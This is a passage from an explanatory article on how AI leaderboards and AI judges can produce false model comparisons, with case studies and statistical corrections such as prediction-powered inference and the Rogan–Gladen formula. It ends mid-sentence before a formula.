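The operators decide how often each model appears and when to retire it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. The mix of questions also changes over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%, so a model retired early keeps a rating based mainly on the older mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model while the mix was changing altered the ranking of the other three.

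Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Since July 2025, it has also given less weight to each vote on pairs of models that are compared often, so that these pairs do not dominate the ratings. This corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired model would have answered newer questions.

Changing how a leaderboard collects votes can introduce new biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the organisation whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. When Arena started counting these votes in May, it added a term to the rating formula for each bias.

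Varying which side each model appears on would largely cancel the preference for the left, but not the preference for models from the organisation whose model a person already chats with. That second preference helps developers whose models people already choose. Some of that advantage may be deserved, if people choose those models because they are better at answering their kind of question.

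## Real comparisons checked against better evidence

Researchers have checked some comparisons against better evidence than the original scores, such as human ratings of every text, known correct answers or later results. They tend to check results that look doubtful and to pick examples that illustrate a problem, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often published comparisons are wrong. But we can look for the source of each error.

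### Essays on four topics

Arawjo used 860 essays by American students who were learning English. Two trained raters had already scored each essay from 1 to 5 for language proficiency. The essays covered four topics (being busy, distance learning, the impact of technology, and positive attitudes), and Arawjo asked whether writing quality differed between them. The same tests would apply if the four groups of texts came from four AI systems.

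Six AI judges from different providers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, scored all 860 essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the weighted kappa between the judges' average and the human raters was 0.66, or "substantial" agreement. The judges' scores for the full set differed by topic (p = 0.00019), with significant differences in three of the six pairs of topics. For example, essays about distance learning scored 0.17 points lower than essays about positive attitudes (p = 0.0003).

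The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference among the four topics (p = 0.47), whose averages ranged from 3.06 to 3.15. The judges had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06, which raised the first topic by 0.21 points relative to the second.

That bias is much larger than it needed to be to produce a false finding. A p-value of 0.0003 means the gap was about 3.6 standard errors, so the standard error for a pair of topics was roughly 0.05 points. At that standard error, a bias of about 0.09 points would give any one comparison an even chance of a false finding. The kappa did not reveal the bias because, as in the simulations, it mostly reflected differences between individual essays. A statistical correction based on the human scores in the sample removed the false result.

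Arawjo chose these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal. The example shows that six judges can produce a false finding even with a respectable kappa, but not how often this happens.

### The better model loses by 13 points

Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B could be checked more reliably because every question was multiple-choice with a known answer. The two judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether that reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer.

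The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means that Qwen was ahead.

| Subject | True lead | According to Mistral Large | According to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Law | 2.6 | 2.5 (−1.4 to 6.4) | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.5) |
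| Engineering | 1.2 | 9.3 (5.6 to 12.8) | 1.2 (−1.9 to 4.3) |

Six of the eight intervals miss the true gap. Five of them exclude zero, so a researcher would have reported a significant winner in each, and in four of those five the winner would have been the wrong model.

In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but Mistral Large marked 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers as correct and 82.6% of Qwen's. It accepted most of both models' wrong answers, 65% of Gemma 3's and 60% of Qwen's. The ranking reversed because Mistral rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's.

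The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers, but only 2.5% of Qwen's. Favouritism towards its own family can't explain this, because the error hurt Gemma 3, which is also a Google model. The matching figures suggest that the cause was in Gemma 3's answers, which perhaps often reached the right letter through incomplete reasoning. If so, the judges were following their instructions, and the mistake was to treat their pass rate as a measure of accuracy.

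In mathematics, Mistral overestimated Qwen by 8.7 points and Gemma 3 by only 3.8, which produced the false win described earlier.

Two of the results were almost exactly right, which Fiedler attributes to luck. In engineering, Gemma 4 rejected about half of the correct answers from each model, so the errors nearly cancelled in the comparison. A researcher who had tested the judge only on engineering might have trusted it in biology, where it was off by 16 points.

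Fiedler picked these two models because their accuracy was similar. Bias can reverse a small true gap more easily than a large one, so we expect fewer wrong winners between models that differ more. One correction Fiedler tried restored Gemma 3's lead in biology but made the lead too large.

### Two judges reach opposite conclusions

Evaluators often have no answer key. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, studied whether medical chatbots treat patients differently depending on gender, race or writing style. An AI model wrote questions from simulated patients with mental health conditions, and three small models produced 29,256 answers. Three small judge models then labeled whether each answer advised the patient to manage the symptoms at home, to seek medical care, or to get tests or see a specialist.

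Two of the judges' judgments led to opposite conclusions about the same answers from one model, Llama3-ChatQA. By OLMo's judgments, patients whose messages lacked detail were more likely to get advice to seek care than patients who wrote in detail, while by Qwen's they were less likely. Both differences were statistically significant.

Chance may have played some part. The dataset has 48 writing styles, which make 1,128 possible pairs. Without a correction for that many comparisons, one or two pairs could show opposite significant results by luck.

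Another explanation is that the judges interpreted the question differently. The third judge, Llama, labeled nearly every answer as recommending both managing symptoms at home and seeking care, while OLMo and Qwen were generally stricter. One judge might count "see a doctor if this gets worse" as advice to seek care, and another might not. If chatbots give such conditional advice more often to people who write vaguely, the two judges could disagree about which group is told to seek care more often.

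Agreement among the judges was poor, with an average kappa of 0.118. Llama and OLMo gave the same verdict on tests and specialists for 97.6% of the answers, but their kappa was zero because almost all the verdicts were "no". OLMo and Qwen, the pair that reached opposite conclusions, had higher kappas than the other pairs: 0.48 for managing symptoms at home and 0.38 for tests and specialists.

Liu and colleagues had no trusted labels for these answers, so we can't tell which judge was right, if either was. All three judges are small, old models, and current ones would probably agree more often. But a study that used only OLMo or only Qwen would have reported a significant result with no sign that the other judge's results contradicted it.

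### Human parity in translation

A well-known dispute from 2018 shows how human raters can miss a real difference. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The paper defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the machine and human translations.

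Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters. The best version of the system averaged 69.0 and the human translations 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings of each. That difference was not significant, and neither were the differences on three other samples of sentences.

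These precautions deal mainly with random error and unlucky samples. They don't help if raters can't see the mistakes that matter. Defining parity as the absence of a significant difference makes this worse, because the fewer mistakes raters notice, the more easily a system achieves parity.

Microsoft released its data, and two teams re-examined the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the machine's translation and the human one. The translators judged both single sentences and whole news articles. Some compared how well each translation conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, while others saw only the English and chose the better text. Here is how often they preferred the human translation, leaving out ties:

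| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When the professionals judged the meaning of single sentences, they did not significantly prefer either translation (p = 0.244), which matches Microsoft's result. They significantly preferred the human translation in the other three conditions.

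In one article, the human translator always gave an app's name as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", because each sentence was translated separately. A rater who sees only one of those sentences can't notice the inconsistency.

The result for the meaning of whole articles is weaker than its p-value of about 0.03 suggests, because four translators judged the same 50 or so articles and the test treated all their choices as independent. The kappas between translators ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. If two translators' choices about the same article had a correlation of 0.2, the p-value would rise to about 0.08, but the preference for the human translator's English in whole articles would still be significant.

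The other team, Toral, Castilho and colleagues, found a problem with the test sentences. Half of the 2,001 "Chinese" sentences were originally English (*Attaining the Unattainable?*, 2018). Translators had translated them into Chinese for an earlier competition, and Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and on the team's measure, the vocabulary of the sentences first written in Chinese was 13% more varied.

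Five people ranked translations of each sentence by a human, Microsoft and Google Translate, and could see the sentences before and after it. The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's when the source text was originally written in Chinese, but Microsoft's scored slightly, though not significantly, higher when it was originally written in English.

Microsoft's own ratings had a similar pattern. When Toral and colleagues re-analysed them, the human translations led by about five points out of 100 on sentences first written in Chinese (p = 0.06 in a model of all the ratings, p < 0.05 in a model of those sentences alone). The lead disappeared on sentences first written in English. The crowd workers had therefore noticed some of the difference, but the English sentences, which were the easier half of the test, obscured it in the combined results.

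Expertise may also have mattered. The two professional translators on the team's panel saw a much larger gap between the human and machine translations than the three bilingual researchers did, and only the professionals' gap was significant. With so few raters, the difference could reflect individual taste as much as training.

The choice of sentences, the lack of context and perhaps the choice of raters all favored the machine. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have fixed these problems. The findings apply to a 2018 system that translated one sentence at a time, so they are weak evidence about whether current models match human translators.

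### Research ideas before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers with ideas generated by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They matched the topics and had an AI model rewrite every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right only 50% of the time. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

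Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.84. Because each idea had several reviewers, the researchers tested the difference in three ways, counting each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored significantly higher in all three tests. With each idea as one data point, the averages were 5.62 and 4.86 (p = 0.03).

Correlated reviews are therefore a poor explanation for the finding, but the three tests would not detect a bias that the reviewers shared, such as a preference for longer proposals. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words, against 902 for the human ones. The reviewers also agreed little with each other. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with those picks only 56.1% of the time, compared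 with 50% expected by chance.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same researchers then tested the ideas by having people carry them out (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers on the results. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

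| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas had been significantly ahead on all four scores, and they fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four. If the 181 new reviews count as independent results, the human ideas were significantly ahead on every score in the table except novelty, but if each project counts once, none of the differences is significant. Si and colleagues report both analyses and conclude that they had too few projects to settle whether the human ideas were better.

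The first reviewers had to guess whether each idea would work, and some scored ideas as if they would. One AI-generated proposal called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the proposal used an AI judge instead. Researchers also replaced the planned human evaluation in five other AI ideas but in no human ideas. Leaving out all six AI ideas did not change the conclusions. Reviewers of the finished papers could also see disappointing results, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs.

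Part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores was probably due to chance. In the first study, all the AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but those that researchers later carried out had averaged 6.0. The human ideas had averaged 5.1 overall and 4.8 among those carried out. When reviewers agree so little, an unusually high score is partly chance, and new reviewers will tend to give a lower one. The AI ideas fell 1.8 points further than the human ideas when measured from the first scores of the ideas carried out, but only about 1.1 points further when measured from the first study's overall averages. Chance doesn't explain the result for novelty, because the ideas carried out had typical first scores and the AI's lead still vanished.

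Judgments of research ideas can also be checked against later publications. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) gave idea generators only the literature from before a cut-off date, then looked for papers from the next 30 months that matched their ideas. Jiang scored each idea by the citations and publication venues of its matching papers. An AI judge found no significant difference between a generator that searched the literature and one that did not (p = 0.584), but the ideas from the generator that searched scored 2.5 times higher on the measure based on later papers (p < 0.001). Ideas that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower on that measure (correlation −0.29).

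The judge may have missed a real difference, but later papers are a questionable standard for testing this. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object that scoring ideas against later papers rewards a model for guessing the path research happened to take. It also penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, and a model may have been trained on the later papers. A very original idea is also less likely to match someone else's paper within 30 months, so the negative correlation could arise even if the judge recognised novelty perfectly.

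### Rankings that held

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark and tested how much its ranking depended on doubtful verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read 200 groups of four related papers. For each group, each model proposed a small experiment and stated which result would disprove its hypothesis. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared every pair of proposals in both orders.

Gemini chose the same winner both times in 950 of the 1,200 comparisons. In the other 250, it changed its mind or called at least one tie. The researchers left these out of the main ranking, then calculated what would happen if every one of them went to the lower-ranked model:

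| Higher-ranked model against lower-ranked model | Consistent wins | Order-sensitive verdicts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 to 38 | 72 | 90 to 110 |
| GPT-5.2 against GLM-5 | 154 to 7 | 39 | 154 to 46 |
| GPT-5.2 against DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180 to 4 | 16 | 180 to 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 against GLM-5 | 143 to 18 | 39 | 143 to 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 against DeepSeek-V3.2 | 166 to 11 | 23 | 166 to 34 |
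| GLM-5 against DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93 to 46 | 61 | 93 to 107 |

The order reversed within each of the two closest pairs, but GPT-5.2 and Claude still beat both of the other models. An ordinary check on sampling error had not revealed that the order within these pairs was fragile. When the researchers resampled the consistent verdicts 10,000 times, they got the same complete ranking every time.

The worst case covers only the verdicts that depended on order. If Gemini prefers a style that GPT-5.2 and Claude share, it will favour them in both orders, and the verdict will count as consistent. Such a preference would have to be strong to move a model between the two tiers. Even in the worst case, GLM-5 would overtake Claude only if 44 of Claude's 143 consistent wins were also wrong. When the researchers reworded parts of some proposals without changing their content, Gemini called every comparison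 between the original and reworded versions a tie, which is some evidence against a strong preference for style.

Other scorers found the same two tiers. A second judge, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, ranked all the systems in the same order. Three computer science students compared 90 of the pairs, and by majority vote GPT-5.2 won 81% of its comparisons, Claude 78%, GLM-5 23% and DeepSeek 21%. The students often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24), so their votes support the gap between the tiers much better than the order within them. Nobody carried out the proposed experiments, and the fall in scores for Si and colleagues' AI ideas suggests that carrying them out could change the results.

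The largest gap in the translation dispute also held up. Microsoft's raters had placed Google Translate far below the new system, and Toral and colleagues' raters, both professional and non-professional, ranked it last for both kinds of source text. A large measured lead can still be false, as Qwen's lead of almost 13 points in biology was.

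## Trials of statistical corrections

In the essay comparison, six AI judges found differences that the human scores did not show, and in the biology comparison two judges picked the wrong winner. An evaluator cannot detect a judge's bias from the judge's scores alone, so researchers usually propose having the judge score every answer and trusted people score a random sample of them, called a calibration set. The evaluator can estimate the judge's bias from the gaps between the two sets of scores and remove it.

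### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method of this kind is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, describe its basic form, which comes to this:

*corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample*

Suppose Florence's judge scores system A an average of 0.50 points above system B on 1,000 questions. She draws 50 of the questions at random and hires trusted raters to score both answers to each. On those 50, A leads by 0.56 points in the judge's scores and 0.04 in the raters', a difference of 0.52. Subtracting that difference from the judge's lead on all 1,000 questions gives A a corrected lead of 0.50 − 0.52 = −0.02 points, almost a tie.

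The 0.52 is itself an estimate from only 50 questions, and another 50 would have given a different figure. The standard error has to include both sources of uncertainty. With *N* questions in total and *n* in the sample, it is roughly:

*√(variance of the judge's differences ÷ N + variance of the human-minus-judge gaps ÷ n)*

If the two standard deviations are 1.5 and 1.3 points, this gives a standard error of √(2.25/1,000 + 1.69/50), or about 0.19 points, nearly all of it from the 50 human ratings. Arawjo warns against subtracting the bias and then treating all the adjusted scores as if people had given them. If Florence did this, her standard error would appear to be 0.05 points, and she would report a difference about 62% of the time even if the systems were equally good.

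Plain PPI can also do worse than ignoring the judge, because it brings in the judge's random error. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge a weight, λ (lambda):

*corrected average = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)*

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 uses the human scores alone. In this form, the formula uses the judge only to check whether the sample was typical. Florence's judge gave A a lead that was 0.06 points larger on the sample than on all 1,000 questions, which suggests that the sample happened to favor A. The best weight in her case is about 0.6.

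| Analysis | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 1,000 questions | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| People only, 50 questions | 0.04 | −0.38 to 0.46 |
| Basic PPI | −0.02 | −0.39 to 0.35 |
| PPI with a weight of 0.6 | 0.00 | −0.33 to 0.33 |

The corrected intervals are about four times as wide as the judge's and only a little narrower than those Florence would get from the human ratings alone.

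The weighted version is never less precise than human scores alone when the calibration set is large, but the weight is hard to estimate from a small set. Arawjo's software therefore pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value, and reports no corrected results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

### Corrected tests on simulated and real scores

Arawjo built PPI versions of nine common significance tests. Tests that compare averages were straightforward to correct. Tests based on ranks were harder, because an answer's rank depends on every other answer in the study and so can't be corrected on its own. For one of these, the Mann–Whitney test, Arawjo restated the question as how likely a random answer from one group is to score higher than a random answer from the other.

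In the simulations described earlier, the corrected tests had a false positive rate near 5%, compared with about 15% to 17% for uncorrected tests. The rate stayed near 5% for each of the nine tests across 2,046 combinations of bias, random error, sample size and type of score, and also on real judges' scores. In a further check with three systems, the corrected tests detected real differences more often than tests on the human labels alone, by 9 percentage points on average and 14 at most.

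In Arawjo's simulated example of interview feedback, the judge's bias toward length hid the gain from the new style rules, and a correction recovered it. The student in the example labelled 15 sessions under each version without knowing which version they came from. The labels agreed with the judge's scores well enough that most evaluators would have been reassured (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Even so, the corrected analysis put the new version ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, compared with a true gain of 1.5 points.

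Arawjo repeated the simulation 60 times with fifteen labels each time. The corrected estimate averaged 1.46 points, very close to the true value, but the correction changed the verdict from a tie to a win in only about 63% of the repetitions.

For the essays, the correction used the human scores of 30 essays per topic. The p-value for a difference between topics rose from 0.00019 to 0.31, and no pair of topics differed significantly. Arawjo then redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times. The corrected overall test was significant in 15 draws (5%), and a researcher who also required a significant difference between two particular topics would have reported a false finding in 3.7% of draws. With the raw judge scores, the false finding appears every time, because those scores do not depend on which essays people label.

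Testing only the 120 human-scored essays, without the judge's scores, would also have produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, so human labels alone protect equally well against false positives. A judge is added to detect real differences with fewer labels, but these essays cannot show that benefit because their topics barely differed. All 300 draws came from the same 860 essays and judge scores, so they test how much the results depend on which essays are labeled, not how the method would perform with new essays or another judge.

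### The Rogan–Gladen formula

For right/wrong grading there is an older correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the formula for a judge's pass rate, given earlier, and solves it for the true accuracy:

*true accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

For the earlier judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the correction turns the 66% pass rate back into the true 60%. The evaluator estimates the two error rates from a calibration set.

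The denominator is Youden's *J*, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in the corrected rate when *J* is 0.6, and 10 points when *J* is 0.1. Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity add further error because they also change the denominator.

Fiedler's biology data give an extreme case. Mistral Large passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers, and its estimated sensitivity on them was 0.746. Its estimated specificity was 0.348, with a 95% interval from 0.211 to 0.488. If the specificity is 0.40, the formula gives Gemma 3 an accuracy of 68%, but if it is 0.30, the result is slightly below zero. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6%.

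Lee and colleagues built a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Its approximate variance is:

*[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ J²*

Here *p* is the pass rate on *n* answers, *θ* is the true accuracy, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the calibration set. Collecting more judge verdicts shrinks only the first term.

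They tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 answers, 200 human labels, and the judge from the example above. At most levels of true accuracy, the ordinary interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, they used GPT-4.1-mini to judge six old models and used a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction brought the average bias in win rates close to zero, and its intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide to rank models with similar win rates.

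The same amount of human labeling may be more useful without the judge. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the calibration set and unlimited verdicts, the judge in the simulation would measure the accuracy of a system that is right 70% of the time to within about 8 percentage points. People grading a random sample of 200 of the system's answers would measure it to within about 6. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for a system that is right half the time, and about 89% for one that is right 80% of the time. In a 2026 conference poster, they report that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough yet.

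### One calibration set for two systems

If a judge's error rates are the same for every system, an evaluator using the Rogan–Gladen formula can measure them once and reuse them for each new system without collecting more human labels.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also works when the calibration set is easier or harder than the real test, whereas prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 grades a system that is 50% accurate, and 75% of the calibration answers are correct. The judge passes 60% of the test answers. It passes 75% of the calibration answers, which equals the share that are correct, so PPI leaves the estimate at 60%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%, which is correct. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

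The formula is accurate only if the judge's error rates are the same for every system. A judge that favours one system has different error rates for different systems, so reusing a calibration set across systems ignores the bias that makes the comparison misleading.

Fiedler tested this on the MMLU-Pro questions, using a third for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared version took the error rates for both models from labels for Qwen's answers. Other versions used labels for each model's own answers. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points in biology, with Mistral Large as the judge. The true lead was 4.8 points. The last column covers both judges and all four subjects.

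| Method | Gemma 3's lead in biology (95% interval) | Intervals that missed the true lead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | 6 of 8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | 6 of 8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | 0 of 8 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 1 of 8 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 2 of 8 |

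Sharing the labels made an error of 17.5 points into one of almost 38. Equal error rates multiply the true gap by *J*, as shown earlier, so a correction that assumes them divides by it:

*corrected gap = raw gap ÷ J*

For Qwen's answers *J* was 0.38, and −12.7 ÷ 0.38 is about −33. As long as *J* is positive, this correction can only enlarge the raw gap, not reverse it. If the judge has picked the wrong winner, shared calibration increases that winner's apparent lead. PPI does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that a version of PPI adapted to use one model's labels for another reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

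Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval covered almost every possible answer. PPI++ did much better, correctly identifying which model led in biology with the same number of labels as the version with shared error rates, split between the two models. However, it estimated the lead at about three times its true size, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

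Fiedler links the poor result to the judge's low accuracy in biology, but bad luck in the calibration questions may also have contributed. When *J* is near zero, PPI++ gives the judge almost no weight (about 0.08 for Gemma 3 here, by Fiedler's formula) and relies on the labelled answers. If Gemma 3 did unusually well on the labelled third of the questions, the estimate would be too high whichever judge Fiedler used. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a similar result of 13.7 points.

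In mathematics, law and engineering, all the PPI++ intervals contained both the true lead and zero. The models differed by less than three points in those subjects, and the correction replaced false winners with inconclusive results.

Testing for a difference in *J* between the two models can miss cases where sharing is unsafe. For the mathematics questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance for both judges, yet sharing still widened Mistral Large's false gap from −4.6 to −8.9 points. Measuring the difference precisely would require labels for both models, which would use up most of the saving. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. That should help if length causes the judge's favouritism, but not if the cause is something the evaluator has not thought of.

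### How many labels a judge is worth

The value of a judge after correction depends on how closely its scores follow human scores from one item to the next. With the best weight, *n* human labels and *N* items in total are worth:

*effective number of labels = n ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Arawjo gives the example of 30 human labels, 300 items and a *ρ*² of 0.4, where the 30 labels are equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 47. Having the judge grade all 300 answers therefore has the same effect as collecting about 17 more human labels. The table gives the equivalent number for 30 labels in other cases.

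| Correlation (*ρ*) | *ρ*² | 300 items | 1,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 37 | 37 | 38 |
| 0.63 | 0.4 | 47 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.77 | 0.6 | 65 | 72 | 75 |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 107 | 134 | 150 |

Improving the judge helps far more than adding items. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. In the simulations, a judge with *ρ*² of 0.4 multiplied the value of the human labels by 1.57 on average, slightly less than the formula predicts.

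The earlier simulations showed that an uncorrected judge can be most misleading when its scores correlate closely with people's. Once a calibration set has removed the bias, a close correlation is purely an advantage.

When systems A and B answer the same questions, the formula should use the correlation between the judge's score differences (A minus B) and the human score differences. A judge whose scores agree well with human scores on individual answers may therefore be much less useful for comparing the two systems.

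### The doubling limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that, with right/wrong grades, *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the system's answers. In that case, an unbiased correction can at most double the effective number of human labels, however many answers the judge grades.

To see why there is a limit, suppose a system is right 90% of the time. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would also be right 90% of the time, but it would be useless. A judge that reads the answers and has the same accuracy can be more useful, but not by much. If it rejects every wrong answer and 11% of the correct ones, it is right about 90% of the time, *ρ*² is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with its verdicts are worth at most 180 human labels alone.

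This is a serious problem for evaluating the newest systems, which may be better at a task than any available judge. The limit rises above twice the human labels only if the judge is more reliable than the system. It is four times the human labels if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, and 20 times if it makes a tenth as many.

Dorner and colleagues compared the limit with real data from MMLU and from experts' verdicts on MT-Bench. All the models are now old. On MMLU, the possible gain was below a factor of two, and often much smaller, for almost every combination of judge and model. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was also below two. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the gain still stayed within the limit for models better than the judge.

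The theorem does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a weak judge can grade a stronger system's answer to a hard mathematics problem if it has the answer key. Dorner and colleagues also point out that the proof is not specific to AI. If crowdworkers are right less often than the system they grade, their labels have the same limited value compared with an expert's.

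### Random samples and sound labels

Every calculation so far assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the answers. If Florence asks people to check only the answers that the judge scored lowest, and the judge's favouritism shows mainly in its high scores, her sample will miss the favouritism and the correction will not remove it. When two systems answer the same questions, people must label both answers to each sampled question. In Arawjo's simulations, paired tests performed best when samples were not quite random.

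A calibration set also loses its value if the evaluator has used it to improve the judge. Florence might find that the judge disagrees with people on some of her 50 questions and reword its instructions until it agrees. The judge would then agree with people more on those 50 questions than on the other 950, and PPI would underestimate the judge's bias.

Perfect agreement in a small sample causes a different problem. If the judge matches people on all 30 labelled answers, PPI estimates a bias of exactly zero with no uncertainty, and the correction does nothing. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers per system to the calibration set, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one slightly too low. These leave the estimated bias at zero but restore some uncertainty.

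The correction also cannot be more accurate than the human ratings it uses, because PPI moves the estimate to the average rating the human raters would have given. If some of Florence's raters copy their scores from a judge that favours A, part of that bias will remain in the corrected result. So would a preference for longer answers that people and judges share. For the essays, the correction worked because Arawjo treated the trained raters' scores as the truth.

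### Modelling the raters

When people do all the scoring, an evaluator may have no better set of labels to use for calibration. Educational testing has a different approach, which is to estimate how harsh each rater is from the overlap between raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a standard version, the many-facet Rasch model, to the ratings of OpenAI's news summaries:

*log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores = quality of the summary − strictness of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold between the two scores*

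If an average rater is equally likely to give a summary a 5 or a 6, a rater who is one unit more severe will choose the 6 27% of the time. The thresholds can differ between raters to account for people who avoid the ends of the scale.

The adjustment changed the ranking of the 19 sources of summaries, which included AI models, human writers, and the first three sentences of each article. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Severe raters had scored one of those two models.

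Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and there are reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 versions of each article they read, so general harshness should already have mostly cancelled out in the raw comparison. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each system because they could not estimate a single model for all the systems from these data. Separate models may not share a zero point, so part of the change in ranking could come from the fitting. Nobody checked either ranking against a known truth.

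Even a perfectly fitted model of rater severity removes only differences between raters. If all 15 raters like A's style, the model's estimate of A's quality will include that shared preference, because the model can't separate it from A being better.

Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, propose a more flexible family of Bayesian models. Besides the terms described earlier, for each grader's harshness and treatment of each system, the evaluator can add one for any other suspected bias. For pairwise comparisons, one of their models is, in outline:

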